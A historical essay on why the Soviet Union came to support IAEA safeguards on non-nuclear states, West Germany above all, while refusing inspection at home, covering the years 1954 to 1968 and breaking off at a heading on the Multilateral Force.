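# Soviet support for IAEA safeguards on other states and on its Warsaw Pact allies

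## IAEA safeguards and the Soviet change of position, 1954 to 1965

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Its safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspections that verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Diversion is the secret transfer of this material to weapons. It is a risk because a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

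The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from its start in 1957 and spent the first years obstructing its safeguards. In 1963 it began to support them, and from then on it worked with the United States to extend inspections to states without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany. Its allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance in Eastern Europe, also came to accept inspectors, but the Soviet Union itself agreed to admit them only in 1985. Historians and diplomats disagree about why a government that regarded foreign inspectors as spies wanted them in other countries. Their explanations depend a good deal on what Moscow did and when.

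### What an inspector does

The agency draws its powers from its statute, which 81 states approved in October 1956. Fischer, who helped to negotiate the statute and worked at the agency until 1981, describes these powers in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Before inspections begin, a state sends the agency design information showing where material enters a plant, where it is kept and where someone could remove it. The operator must keep accounts of the material, and the agency receives regular reports on them. Inspectors then visit the plant to compare the reports with the operator's books, and the books with the material present. To reduce this work, they put numbered seals on containers and reactor lids. Opening a container or lid breaks its seal, so an intact seal at the next visit is good evidence that the contents have not moved.

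The arithmetic is that of a warehouse. Reactor fuel comes in closed metal elements, which an inspector can count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has 500 elements on site on 1 January. During the year it receives 100 new ones and ships 80 spent ones to a reprocessing plant, where chemists separate plutonium from used fuel. The books should then show:

500 + 100 − 80 = 520 elements

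If the inspector counts only 500 elements, 20 are missing. Their importance depends on how much plutonium they contain. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so 100 megawatts over 300 days yield about 30 kilograms. If the operator unloads 100 elements a year, each spent element holds some 300 grams. Twenty would hold 6 kilograms, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb. The agency's first safeguards system also had a ceiling of 100 megawatts of heat, which is why a later dispute over larger reactors was substantive.

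Specialists call the gap between the recorded and counted amounts of nuclear material "material unaccounted for". At a reactor it should be zero. A reprocessing plant handles material as liquid or powder, which inspectors have to measure, and measurement errors leave a gap even when nobody has taken anything. When ten IAEA inspectors tested their procedures at the West Valley reprocessing plant in New York State in 1967, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent of the material that had passed through, according to Fischer.

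An inspector who finds something wrong has no power to stop it, but reports it to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, the executive body on which the leading nuclear states hold near-permanent seats. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Soviet Union proposed involving the Security Council, where it could veto any action.

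The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that bear on the safeguarded items. The rules that the Board adopted in June 1961 were much weaker. A state could reject an individual inspector, normally had a week's notice of each visit, and could prescribe the route by which the inspector entered and left the country. Fischer attributes these limits to governments' alarm at having foreigners inside their most advanced plants, and to their fear of industrial and military espionage. Moscow's fear of espionage was extreme, but many other governments shared it.

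### Item-specific and comprehensive safeguards

IAEA safeguards applied only where the agency had helped with a project or where the governments concerned asked for them, typically because a supplier had made them a condition of sale. Joining the agency did not by itself oblige a state to accept inspection. Such safeguards are called item-specific because they cover particular plants or supplies. The agency's 1965 system, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66, is of this kind. Under it, a state could lawfully run an unsafeguarded reactor alongside a safeguarded one, and all the material at the safeguarded reactor might be accounted for while the other made plutonium for bombs.

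Comprehensive safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The Board approved the model agreement for them, INFCIRC/153, in 1971. Inspectors can now follow material from plant to plant throughout a country's nuclear industry. In exchange, governments obtained tighter limits on routine visits, during which inspectors normally have access only to "strategic points" in a plant, agreed beforehand by the state and the agency.

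The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made comprehensive safeguards the general rule, but Article III requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

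Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by treaty in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. They gave Euratom its own inspectors, whose rights were worded almost identically to those of IAEA inspectors. In November 1958 the United States signed an agreement that left Euratom to check the use of American material in the six countries. Sterling Cole, a former American congressman and the IAEA's first Director General, had protested to President Eisenhower during the negotiations, but without success. The agreement kept IAEA safeguards out of most of Western Europe until 1978. Soviet diplomats later dismissed Euratom safeguards as self-inspection because allies were inspecting allies. Fischer records that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had made the same objection at a meeting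 in Washington in June 1958.

### Soviet opposition, 1954 to 1962

Moscow had refused foreign inspection on its own soil since the 1940s. In 1946 it turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, send in its own inspectors and punish violators without a great-power veto. Secrecy was part of Soviet defence, because while the United States had far more bombs, the locations of Soviet plants would have given its air force a list of targets. Quester (1972) recounts in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Soviet spokesmen publicly called American demands for verification espionage, and argued that states which had negotiated in good faith needed no foreigners to police them.

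Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The Soviet Union at first dismissed the idea, replying in 1954 that the great powers should renounce nuclear weapons before doing anything else. But one of its early objections was that the plan provided too little control. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, complained to his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that it would scatter stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better. Fischer reports that when the Soviets asked how Washington meant to prevent such stockpiles, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found".

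In July 1955 Moscow agreed to join the negotiations on the statute. It offered the future agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235, and in expert talks on safeguards it was ready to commit itself, at least in principle, to a strong system. By the next year it was much less willing. From February to April 1956 twelve governments, now including the Soviet Union and India, worked out the statute in Washington. India, which planned to run its CIRUS research reactor on natural uranium, wanted that material exempt from safeguards. It also wanted to postpone the question of safeguards until the agency existed and could settle terms with each government separately. The Soviet delegation gave India some support, and itself pressed for a small budget, narrow responsibilities and strong rights for member states. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these attempts, but India won a phrase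 that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". The Soviet Union joined in the unanimous vote for the statute that October.

Moscow used no inspectors in its own nuclear trade. A country that received a Soviet reactor had to promise to use it peacefully and to return the used fuel. Quester thinks Soviet aid on these terms very likely sped up China's progress toward the bomb, but he doubts that Moscow intended this.

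Once the agency began work, the Soviet Union fought its safeguards at nearly every step. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for a safeguards division. In June 1958 India proposed doing without the division for the time being. The Soviet Union, its allies, Egypt and Indonesia backed the motion, which failed by 17 votes to 6. In January 1959 the Board approved the agency's first safeguards, for a Japanese research reactor and the three tons of Canadian uranium that fuelled it, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. Critics, including the Soviet and Indian governors, thought the measures excessive. In 1960 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the member states, split 43 to 19 over a draft general system of safeguards. The Board adopted the system on 31 January 1961 against Soviet and Indian opposition. It covered reactors only up to 100 megawatts. By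 that time, Fischer writes, the Soviets were describing safeguards as a capitalist spider's web that would throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries.

Vasily Emelyanov, who was also the Soviet governor on the IAEA's Board, made the fullest statement of the Soviet case at the General Conference on 19 September 1962 (IAEA, *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting*, 1962). He argued that the agency existed to promote atomic energy, that its statute made control a secondary function, and that the United States had spent five years trying to make it the main one. He called the safeguards system premature and "a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement". He said that nobody had needed it, that about a third of the members had opposed it, and that nobody had applied it in two years. He also said that scientists at the NORA experimental reactor in Norway who wanted to rearrange fuel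 elements for an experiment had to wait for the Board to meet and give permission.

Those two complaints are hard to reconcile, since rules that nobody applied could hardly have delayed the Norwegians. Other users did not share his view of the burden either. A year later the Finnish delegate, whose country had also obtained reactor fuel through the agency, told the conference that safeguards had caused no difficulties, though he credited sensible inspectors and wanted the rules rewritten. Emelyanov's strongest point was that safeguards were out of proportion to the agency's few supplies. It had arranged only six supplies of material or equipment in three years and had released three of the recipients from safeguards. In February 1962 the Board had agreed to inspect four reactors in the United States, which had offered them so that the agency could test its methods. Emelyanov considered this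 a senseless decision that all the members would have to pay for.

### Dating the change

In June 1963, nine months after that speech, the Soviet Union voted to extend the 1961 safeguards system to reactors of 100 megawatts and above, including the power stations that India and Japan were buying. According to Fischer, the Soviet governor joined in approving the extension provisionally and in calling for a review of the whole system. Emelyanov told a startled Board that his government had always regarded applying safeguards as the agency's most important task.

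His own speech the previous September contradicts the word "always". The remark itself also calls for some caution, because Fischer takes it from a book that Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French governor, published in 1980, seventeen years after the event. The evidence for the vote is stronger. Quester, writing in 1972, also says that the Soviet Union consistently opposed IAEA inspection until 1963.

The month is less certain. Fischer dates the Board's agreement on large reactors to February 1963, then describes the Soviet vote of June as though it were a separate decision. The agency's own papers point to a single decision in two stages. An article in the IAEA's bulletin dates the provisional approval to June 1963, and the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) dates the final approval to 26 February 1964, so "February 1963" is probably a slip for the second date. The change therefore falls between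 19 September 1962 and June 1963. It came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 but before the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground on 5 August 1963, so the signed treaty cannot have caused it.

The Soviet change of position was not obvious from public speeches in the autumn of 1963. Emelyanov had attacked the agency's safeguards at the previous General Conference and supposedly embraced them in June, but he did not mention them in his long address to the conference on 26 September. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963) shows that he spoke about the test ban, technical assistance, the budget, plasma physics and the voyages of an atomic icebreaker.

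The Soviet silence was still significant, because Moscow's old partners were still objecting to the extension. Egypt's delegate had told the same meeting that it would create "a fictitious feeling of security" and asked for a delay. That afternoon Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, said that India could not accept the extension as it stood. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1963) summarises his complaint that the system worked best on "those least capable of dangerous activities" and left alone the countries that could build weapons without outside help. Soviet delegates had sided with India on safeguards since 1956, but this time Emelyanov did not support it. The Polish delegate declared that everyone agreed on safeguards for reactors above 100 megawatts, provided that the safeguards respected national sovereignty and served only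 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The votes at the conference are less direct evidence of the Soviet change of position. Seventeen states sponsored the resolution on the extension, none of them from the Soviet bloc, and it passed in committee by 51 votes to 3 with 3 abstentions. The committee's report, the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguard System* (1963), gives no breakdown by country. However, the Soviet Union and its close allies had eight delegations at the agency, counting the separate ones from Ukraine and Byelorussia. Only six delegations opposed the resolution or abstained, so the bloc cannot all have done so. Three years earlier, the first system had drawn 19 votes against.

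Fischer gives the vote in the full conference as 57 to 4 with 6 abstentions, and says that the delegates endorsed the extension. But the text they adopted on 30 September, the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguards System* (1963), only "takes note" of the Board's action and requests that the governors consider India's proposed amendments before putting the extension into effect. Fischer reports no vote count for the Board's final approval in February 1964, so the June 1963 vote remains the best evidence of a Soviet decision in favour.

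The Board's promised review showed more clearly how far Moscow had moved. A working group under Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian physicist who had also guided the first system to approval, rewrote the rules within a year. The old text was so hard to follow that few people besides its drafters understood it, and the drafters had not dared to change even its wording for fear of reopening the quarrel. The new text, INFCIRC/66, covered reactors of every size in plainer language. The Board approved it provisionally in February 1965 by 22 votes to none, with South Africa and Switzerland abstaining. The General Conference endorsed it unanimously that September, with the Soviet Union and India both agreeing, and the Board's final approval was also unanimous. Fischer credits the new Soviet attitude with much of this, and with the system's extension to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants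 in 1968.

Soviet support for safeguards was still limited in 1965. The new system covered only specific items and bound only states that had asked for it, and no IAEA inspector worked in the Soviet Union or in the territory of its Warsaw Pact allies. Moscow also changed its position more slowly at the Geneva disarmament talks than at the IAEA in Vienna. The draft non-proliferation treaty that the United States put forward that year required IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, which left room for Euratom. Quester notes that the Soviet draft that followed had no provision for inspection.

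## The Soviet justification: as much control as disarmament

Soviet diplomats supported inspection abroad but refused it at home. They argued on principle that control, their usual word for verification, should match the disarmament it verifies. In their view, inspectors could check whether a state that had renounced nuclear weapons was keeping its promise. But a state that kept its weapons had made no comparable promise, so inspectors there would have nothing to verify and could only collect information about its defences.

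The argument is that only states that have renounced nuclear weapons need inspectors. Suppose two reactors each make 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, and 6 kilograms go missing from each. If the first is in a country that has promised never to build a bomb, the loss suggests that its government has broken that promise. If the second is in a country that lawfully builds bombs, its government may have put the plutonium into a warhead, but no treaty forbids that, so an inspector would have no violation to report.

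### The 1947 proposal

The same rule can also lead to inspection of every state, which Moscow proposed in 1947 in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly had created the commission in January 1946 to plan the elimination of atomic weapons and the control of atomic energy. Its members were the states on the Security Council, plus Canada. In June 1946 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered the American Baruch Plan with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons and required the destruction of existing ones within three months. The draft provided for no international inspection and left each government to punish violations under its own laws. On 11 June 1947 Gromyko added a plan for inspectors.

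Bertrand Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation and later a French governor of the IAEA, reprints the Soviet plan in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). An International Control Commission would recruit inspectors from many countries and send them periodically to uranium mines and to plants that produced atomic materials or energy. They could enter any of these sites, weigh and analyse the material, check the accounts and stocks, and ask governments for explanations. If they suspected a violation of the ban, they could open a special investigation. The commission could recommend action against violators to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet delegate refused a suggestion of permanent inspectors, saying that constant inspection would turn into "supervision and management".

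All this applied to every country that joined, including the Soviet Union. Goldschmidt considers the plan the greatest opening of Soviet territory that Moscow ever proposed. He also notes that it closely resembles the NPT. Under both, states keep their nuclear plants and their right to peaceful research, and inspectors periodically check the accounts. The 1947 plan also covered uranium mines, which NPT safeguards leave out. The main difference is that the 1947 plan required all states to renounce the bomb and admit inspectors, while the NPT requires this only of non-nuclear-weapon states. Both arrangements fit the Soviet principle of as much control as disarmament, because the states that must admit inspectors are the ones that renounce the bomb.

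However, the plan was very hard to accept because it required the ban on atomic weapons to enter into force before governments concluded the agreement on inspection. The United States, which had about two dozen bombs by mid-1948, would have had to give them up before any inspector entered the Soviet Union. The commission rejected the plan on 5 April 1948 by 9 votes to 2. The majority said that it would neither prevent diversion nor detect secret plants, and that no nation could be expected to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be stopped from making them. Goldschmidt, who helped to write that reply, later found it ironic that 127 countries without nuclear weapons had since joined the NPT and done what he and his colleagues had called completely unrealistic.

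It is hard to say whether Moscow meant the offer. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, as part of a programme that produced a bomb in 1949. Goldschmidt thinks the Soviet leadership may have been certain the West would refuse, in which case it risked nothing. He also finds it curious that Soviet diplomats never mentioned the 1947 plan when Western governments adopted its approach, first for the IAEA and then for the NPT. A government that had followed one principle for twenty years might have been expected to say so, but the precedent was awkward because it would have reminded everyone that the Soviet Union had once offered to open its own plants.

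### From the Zorin-McCloy principles to Tsarapkin

The rule reappeared in September 1961, when Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, issued a Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations. The sixth principle called for strict international control, whose nature and extent would depend on the disarmament measures under way at each stage. McCloy wanted to add that inspectors should also check whether the forces a state kept stayed within the agreed limits. Zorin refused, writing to McCloy that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments, and they left the clause out.

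Zorin and McCloy disagreed over a real problem. Suppose a state declares 500 missiles and promises to reduce them to 400. Under Zorin's rule, inspectors would watch it destroy 100 missiles. But if it had hidden another 200, it would still have 600, and the inspectors would not know. Under McCloy's rule, they could search for the hidden missiles, but they would also learn where the 400 permitted missiles were, which the Soviet military would most want to keep secret.

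A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons avoids this difficulty for most of its parties. A non-nuclear-weapon state keeps no nuclear weapons, so inspectors can examine all its nuclear material without learning anything about a lawful arsenal. Zorin's rule therefore allowed very thorough inspection of such a state but no inspection of a state that had given up nothing.

Moscow was slow to draw this conclusion in Geneva. It first put forward a draft treaty without inspection. Then, on 3 March 1966, Semyon Tsarapkin told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum, that Moscow would consider IAEA safeguards on states without nuclear weapons.

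This was only a promise to consider safeguards. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet negotiator, recalls in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that Tsarapkin soon left to become ambassador in Bonn. On 28 April Tsarapkin's successor, Aleksei Roshchin, defended the Soviet draft at length without proposing any inspection, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Meeting* (1966).

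Soviet delegates in Vienna were more forthcoming. On 22 September 1966 their spokesman at the IAEA's General Conference, Morokhov, supported extending safeguards to reprocessing plants, arguing that they should logically cover the whole fuel cycle. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the One Hundred and Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1967), he also cautioned that safeguards could make the spread of nuclear weapons harder "to some extent", but that only a treaty could block access to them. Like the 1947 plan, he treated inspection as a way to support a promise rather than replace it.

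A year later the principle appeared in a draft of Article III. The text that Roshchin offered the Americans on 1 September 1967 applied safeguards to non-nuclear-weapon states "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of their obligations under the treaty. An internal U.S. Department of State history of the negotiations reproduces the draft.

### Civilian reactors

The principle gives an obvious reason to keep inspectors out of weapons plants and a less obvious one to keep them out of power stations. The Soviet Union could lawfully use plutonium from its power stations in bombs, as in the example of the two reactors, so counting that plutonium would not show whether Moscow had renounced anything.

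But nuclear-weapon states do promise, in Article I of the treaty, not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. If the 6 kilograms missing from the second reactor had gone secretly to an ally's bomb programme, the supplier would have broken the treaty, and an inspector at the reactor might have found the first evidence. If controls should match what a state has promised, they should cover this promise too.

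In Geneva on 28 September 1967, the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, complained that everyone talked about loopholes in the peaceful programmes of non-nuclear states, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He saw a more dangerous loophole in the lack of any check on transfers by the nuclear powers. He had in mind China, which had described the spread of nuclear weapons as an encouragement to revolutionary peoples and opposed signing any treaty against it.

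A defender of the Soviet position could reply that inspecting power stations would not solve Trivedi's problem. A government with a military stockpile can supply an ally from it without creating any discrepancy in its civilian accounts. Inspectors would have to enter weapons plants to check Article I properly. Roshchin's draft placed the check in the receiving state instead, by forbidding exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards applied to it there. That would control open trade but not reveal a secret transfer.

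The reply is a good one, but it shows only that inspecting Soviet power stations would have added little to the verification of the treaty, not that it would have done any harm. The United States and Britain had the same exemption and still offered to open civilian plants to inspection. Moscow needed a further reason to refuse, most likely the fear of espionage that it had expressed since the 1940s.

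### The equality objection

Many governments saw this as a question of fairness. Eight of the committee's members belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In November 1965 the General Assembly had adopted resolution 2028, which set five principles for a non-proliferation treaty. One of them required "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India was the resolution's lead co-sponsor, as Sood notes in his account of Indian nuclear policy. In August 1966 the eight complained in a joint memorandum that neither the American nor the Soviet draft fully reflected these principles.

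On 27 June 1967, Trivedi explained what India meant by balance. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he was tired of hearing that non-aligned states wanted compensation for giving up the bomb. He said they wanted every country, including the existing nuclear powers, to stop producing nuclear weapons. He denied that this was a demand for disarmament, because no country would have to destroy a weapon. He added that British and French delegates had themselves said in the 1950s that nuclear weapons would keep spreading unless the existing powers stopped making them.

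In September he applied the same reasoning to inspection. He said control must be "universal, objective and non-discriminatory". India preferred to limit it to fissile material, to transfers of weapons and weapon technology, and to the plants that made weapon-grade material, such as enrichment and chemical separation plants. He did not consider mines, fuel fabrication plants and reactors a military danger by themselves. If others wanted wider control, India would accept it so long as it covered all nations. He wanted to delete the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from Article III. The nuclear powers would then have to decide how much inspection they could bear themselves, and everyone else would accept the same amount. He saw no sense in suspecting only the weak and unarmed when the states with the weapons gave more cause for suspicion.

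He also cited the Zorin-McCloy principles against their sponsors. The fifth principle required that disarmament measures give no state a military advantage and that "security is ensured equally for all". He thought a treaty that let five states go on building bombs while prohibiting all others from starting could not meet that requirement.

Romania, a Soviet ally, also asked for equal control in Geneva that day. At the IAEA conference in September 1966, the delegate of the Philippines, an American ally, had called for safeguards in all member states, "great and small alike".

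India objected mainly to the treaty's unequal promises. If every state had agreed to stop making weapons, as Trivedi wanted, the Soviet principle would have required inspection of every state. This would have been close to the 1947 plan, except that states would have kept their existing bombs. Moscow could therefore defend the one-sided inspection by pointing to the treaty's purpose, but it still had to defend the unequal promises.

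It did so mainly by arguing that a limited treaty was urgent. On 1 February 1966 the Czechoslovak delegate, Zdeněk Černík, told the committee that a non-proliferation treaty could not solve every problem of disarmament and security. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1966), he warned that linking it to other measures would complicate and delay it. Roshchin said in April that the treaty was a step towards ending underground tests, creating nuclear-free zones, banning the use of nuclear weapons and finally destroying them, not an end in itself. According to a record published by the United Nations, a Soviet speaker at the General Assembly likewise denied that his government wanted a "nuclear monopoly". Moscow also offered a clause forbidding nuclear attack on non-nuclear parties that had no nuclear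 weapons on their territory.

The sense of urgency was probably sincere. Timerbaev reports that Gromyko, by then foreign minister, went to New York in September 1966 with instructions that a treaty would be immeasurably harder to achieve later. But none of these replies explained why a Soviet power station should be exempt from rules that would apply to an Indian one. They also set no date for the nuclear powers to stop making weapons, so India had only those powers' word that a second step would follow the first.

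The American reply dealt more directly with inspection. William Foster, the chief American delegate, told the committee on 28 April 1966 that his government favoured safeguards on peaceful nuclear facilities in all countries. He agreed that this was "not a one-way street", and announced that the IAEA could practise its methods at the West Valley reprocessing plant. The United States accepted equality in principle, but it offered access voluntarily and did not propose to make it a treaty obligation.

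The Americans privately knew this was a weak point. In September 1967 they considered amending Roshchin's draft to state openly that safeguards would not apply in any nuclear-weapon state. According to the U.S. State Department's history, the delegation in Geneva advised against the change because it would raise awkward questions about uninspected activities in those states. Canada had also objected to the discrimination, and Soviet arguments of principle had not persuaded it otherwise. It told its NATO allies that month that it was prepared to reconsider because the Soviets simply would not accept safeguards, provided that Washington and London publicly agreed to accept them on their own peaceful activities.

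### The nationality of inspectors

Support for IAEA inspection might also have brought Moscow a practical benefit, since the agency recruited inspectors from its member states and some of them would be Soviet citizens. At the General Conference in September 1966, Morokhov complained, according to the IAEA, of "some discrimination" against inspectors from socialist countries when the agency chose people for inspections. He said his government had raised the matter repeatedly in recent years. The French worried that an inspector arriving at a plant in Western Europe might be Russian.

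There is very little evidence that Moscow supported safeguards partly to learn about Western nuclear technology, although a Soviet inspector in a West German plant would have seen how its equipment worked as well as how much plutonium it held. Morokhov's complaint shows that Moscow wanted its citizens to take part in inspections, but it could have wanted this for prestige, or to make sure that Western inspectors were not lenient with West Germany. Moscow also could not count on getting its own people into any particular plant, because states could turn down individual inspectors. The Soviet Union was not short of nuclear technology, either. In the same speech, Morokhov described a 350-megawatt fast reactor under construction there, which he called the largest of its kind yet designed.

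Soviet conduct in the negotiations also gives little support to the idea that access to Western technology was an important aim. The U.S. Department of State records that in September 1967 Soviet diplomats told the Americans they did not expect IAEA safeguards to apply to a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble. If such access had been important to them, they would probably have insisted on safeguards there.

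## The view that West Germany was the target

The Soviet principle of control explained why inspectors could stay out of the Soviet Union, but it did not explain why Moscow wanted them in other countries. The most common explanation is that Moscow wanted inspectors in West Germany. Bonn would probably not have signed a treaty that singled it out, so Moscow backed a rule for all states without nuclear weapons and accepted that inspectors would also go to countries that worried it much less.

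This view is right only if Soviet leaders wanted to prevent a West German bomb and thought that IAEA inspectors would help. There is plenty of evidence for the first condition, but less evidence connects West Germany with inspection, and most of it comes from one man's book.

### Soviet warnings, 1956 to 1968

The Soviet government was already warning of a West German bomb while the six Western European governments were negotiating the Euratom treaty. On 12 July 1956 it declared that the new community would serve Western military blocs and lead to the lifting of limits on atomic energy in West Germany. Timerbaev quotes the declaration's conclusion that "a revanchist West Germany" could then organise its own production of atomic weapons. "Revanchist" was the usual Soviet word for West Germans who wanted to recover the territory Germany had lost in 1945.

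Nine days before the six signed the treaty, the Soviet foreign minister repeated the warning. Gromyko (1957) wrote in *Mémorandum du ministre des affaires étrangères de l'U.R.S.S* that West German revanchists would use Euratom to accumulate nuclear material and start making weapons as soon as they could. Some in Western Europe hoped that Euratom would keep West German atomic energy under control. Gromyko replied that French governments had promised the same of the European Coal and Steel Community and of the Paris agreements on West German rearmament, and that both promises had proved illusory.

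Gromyko proposed an atomic organisation for the whole of Europe, open to the United States, but did not ask for inspectors. The organisation would be a regional section of the IAEA and might run joint research institutes. Timerbaev writes that Moscow knew the proposal had no chance of success but wanted to try every means of stopping Euratom. For the next five years, Soviet governors in Vienna opposed IAEA safeguards, even though these might one day have covered West German reactors. The Soviet warnings therefore came almost seven years before Soviet support for safeguards. Fear of West Germany can explain the 1963 change only if something had made the danger look closer or inspection look more useful.

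The clearest link between West Germany and inspection comes from a private conversation in September 1966. Morokhov, the Soviet delegate, told Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was the main Soviet concern. He apparently had in mind a bargain in which Moscow would have to arrange for Eastern Europe to accept IAEA safeguards if Washington could persuade Bonn to build its reactors under them. He added that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons would take stricter safeguards than the agency's existing ones. In December Seaborg told Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, of his strong impression that Moscow would accept compulsory safeguards if they did not apply in the Soviet Union and if the treaty did not treat Euratom as the IAEA's equal.

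Morokhov was speaking in private, so propaganda is a less likely motive, but he was also bargaining and might have exaggerated a fear to win a concession. His words come from Seaborg's diary, through Timerbaev's Russian version and a rough English translation of it. The translation renders safeguards as "guarantees" or "monitoring", and the proposed bargain reads more like a prediction.

Timerbaev, who wrote as a historian, had also negotiated for the Soviet side in New York and Geneva, helped to prepare its positions in Moscow, and contributed to the compromise on Article III. He therefore knew what Soviet officials told each other, but he also had reason to present their policy as consistent and successful. According to him, the Foreign Ministry raised safeguards with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, several times. The leadership, he says, was concerned about the growth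 of nuclear industry in several countries, most of all West Germany, and wanted strict international control over it. When Western governments insisted on Euratom's own inspectors, the Politburo became more favourable to IAEA inspectors.

He also cites the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, for the view that Moscow changed its mind about the IAEA mainly to keep Germany from developing a nuclear capability. In support, he quotes a foreign policy paper of 13 January 1967, which the Politburo approved and the translation describes as a note from Dobrynin to Gromyko. The quoted passage names only West Germany, calling for an agreement that would deny access to nuclear weapons "in any form to West Germany and other nonnuclear countries". But the passage concerns weapons rather than inspectors, and the paper dates from more than three years after the Soviet vote for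 safeguards in Vienna. It is good evidence of what Moscow wanted from the treaty, but not of why it had changed its position in 1963.

By 1968 Soviet diplomats were adapting the argument to their listeners. In March the Foreign Ministry secretly ordered its ambassadors in Warsaw, Prague, East Berlin and four other capitals to stress that keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany served all the socialist countries (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Instructions to Soviet Ambassadors in Socialist States*, 1968). Nearly sixty other governments received a message about the general danger of a chain reaction in which more and more states would acquire the bomb. It warned of "the forces of aggression, militarism, and revanchism" without identifying them (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State*, 1968). Only the confidential notes for the ambassadors named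 West Germany as an opponent of the treaty.

### What West Germany could have built

West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave this undertaking, which also covered biological and chemical weapons, in October 1954, when the Western powers agreed to admit West Germany to NATO. The promise did not rule out accepting nuclear weapons from an ally or helping to make them in another country. In 1957 and 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers discussed developing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and stopped the project. The Western allies, to whom Adenauer had made the promise, could also agree to change it without consulting Moscow.

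By the mid-1960s West Germany was building a large nuclear industry. The research centre at Karlsruhe had two heavy-water reactors, and the first big power station started up at Gundremmingen in Bavaria in 1966. In 1967 electricity companies ordered two more stations of over 600 megawatts each.

Even a fairly small reactor made enough plutonium to matter. The larger of the two at Karlsruhe, known as the MZFR, used natural uranium and produced about 200 megawatts of heat. At the same rough rate of one gram per megawatt-day, 300 days of operation would yield:

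200 megawatts × 300 days × 1 gram = 60,000 grams, or 60 kilograms

That is enough for about ten bombs, at 6 kilograms of plutonium each. But plutonium becomes less suitable for weapons the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so the operator would have had to unload the fuel early and lose electricity. The fuel would then have had to be reprocessed. West Germany's first reprocessing plant, also at Karlsruhe, did not open until 1971, so in 1966 the government would have needed a secret plant or foreign help.

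West Germany therefore had the makings of a weapons programme but no programme. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a study based on American and West German archives, calls this a latent capability. A state with enrichment or reprocessing plants, even relatively small ones, can produce weapon material if it decides to, whatever its original reason for building them. Lahti concludes that West Germany kept the option open but could hardly have used it on its own, because it depended on its allies for protection, their troops were stationed on its territory, and other powers would probably have reacted strongly to any attempt.

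Safeguards are well suited to a latent capability because they leave the plants and expertise in place but make it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed. Concern about such a capability could explain the timing of Soviet policy better than a constant fear of German revenge does. When Gromyko wrote his memorandum in March 1957, West Germany had not started up any reactors, so inspectors would have had almost nothing to count, whereas ten years later they would have had a good deal. Timerbaev's account of the Politburo's concern about nuclear industry fits this explanation, although he does not say when the concern arose.

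### The Multilateral Force

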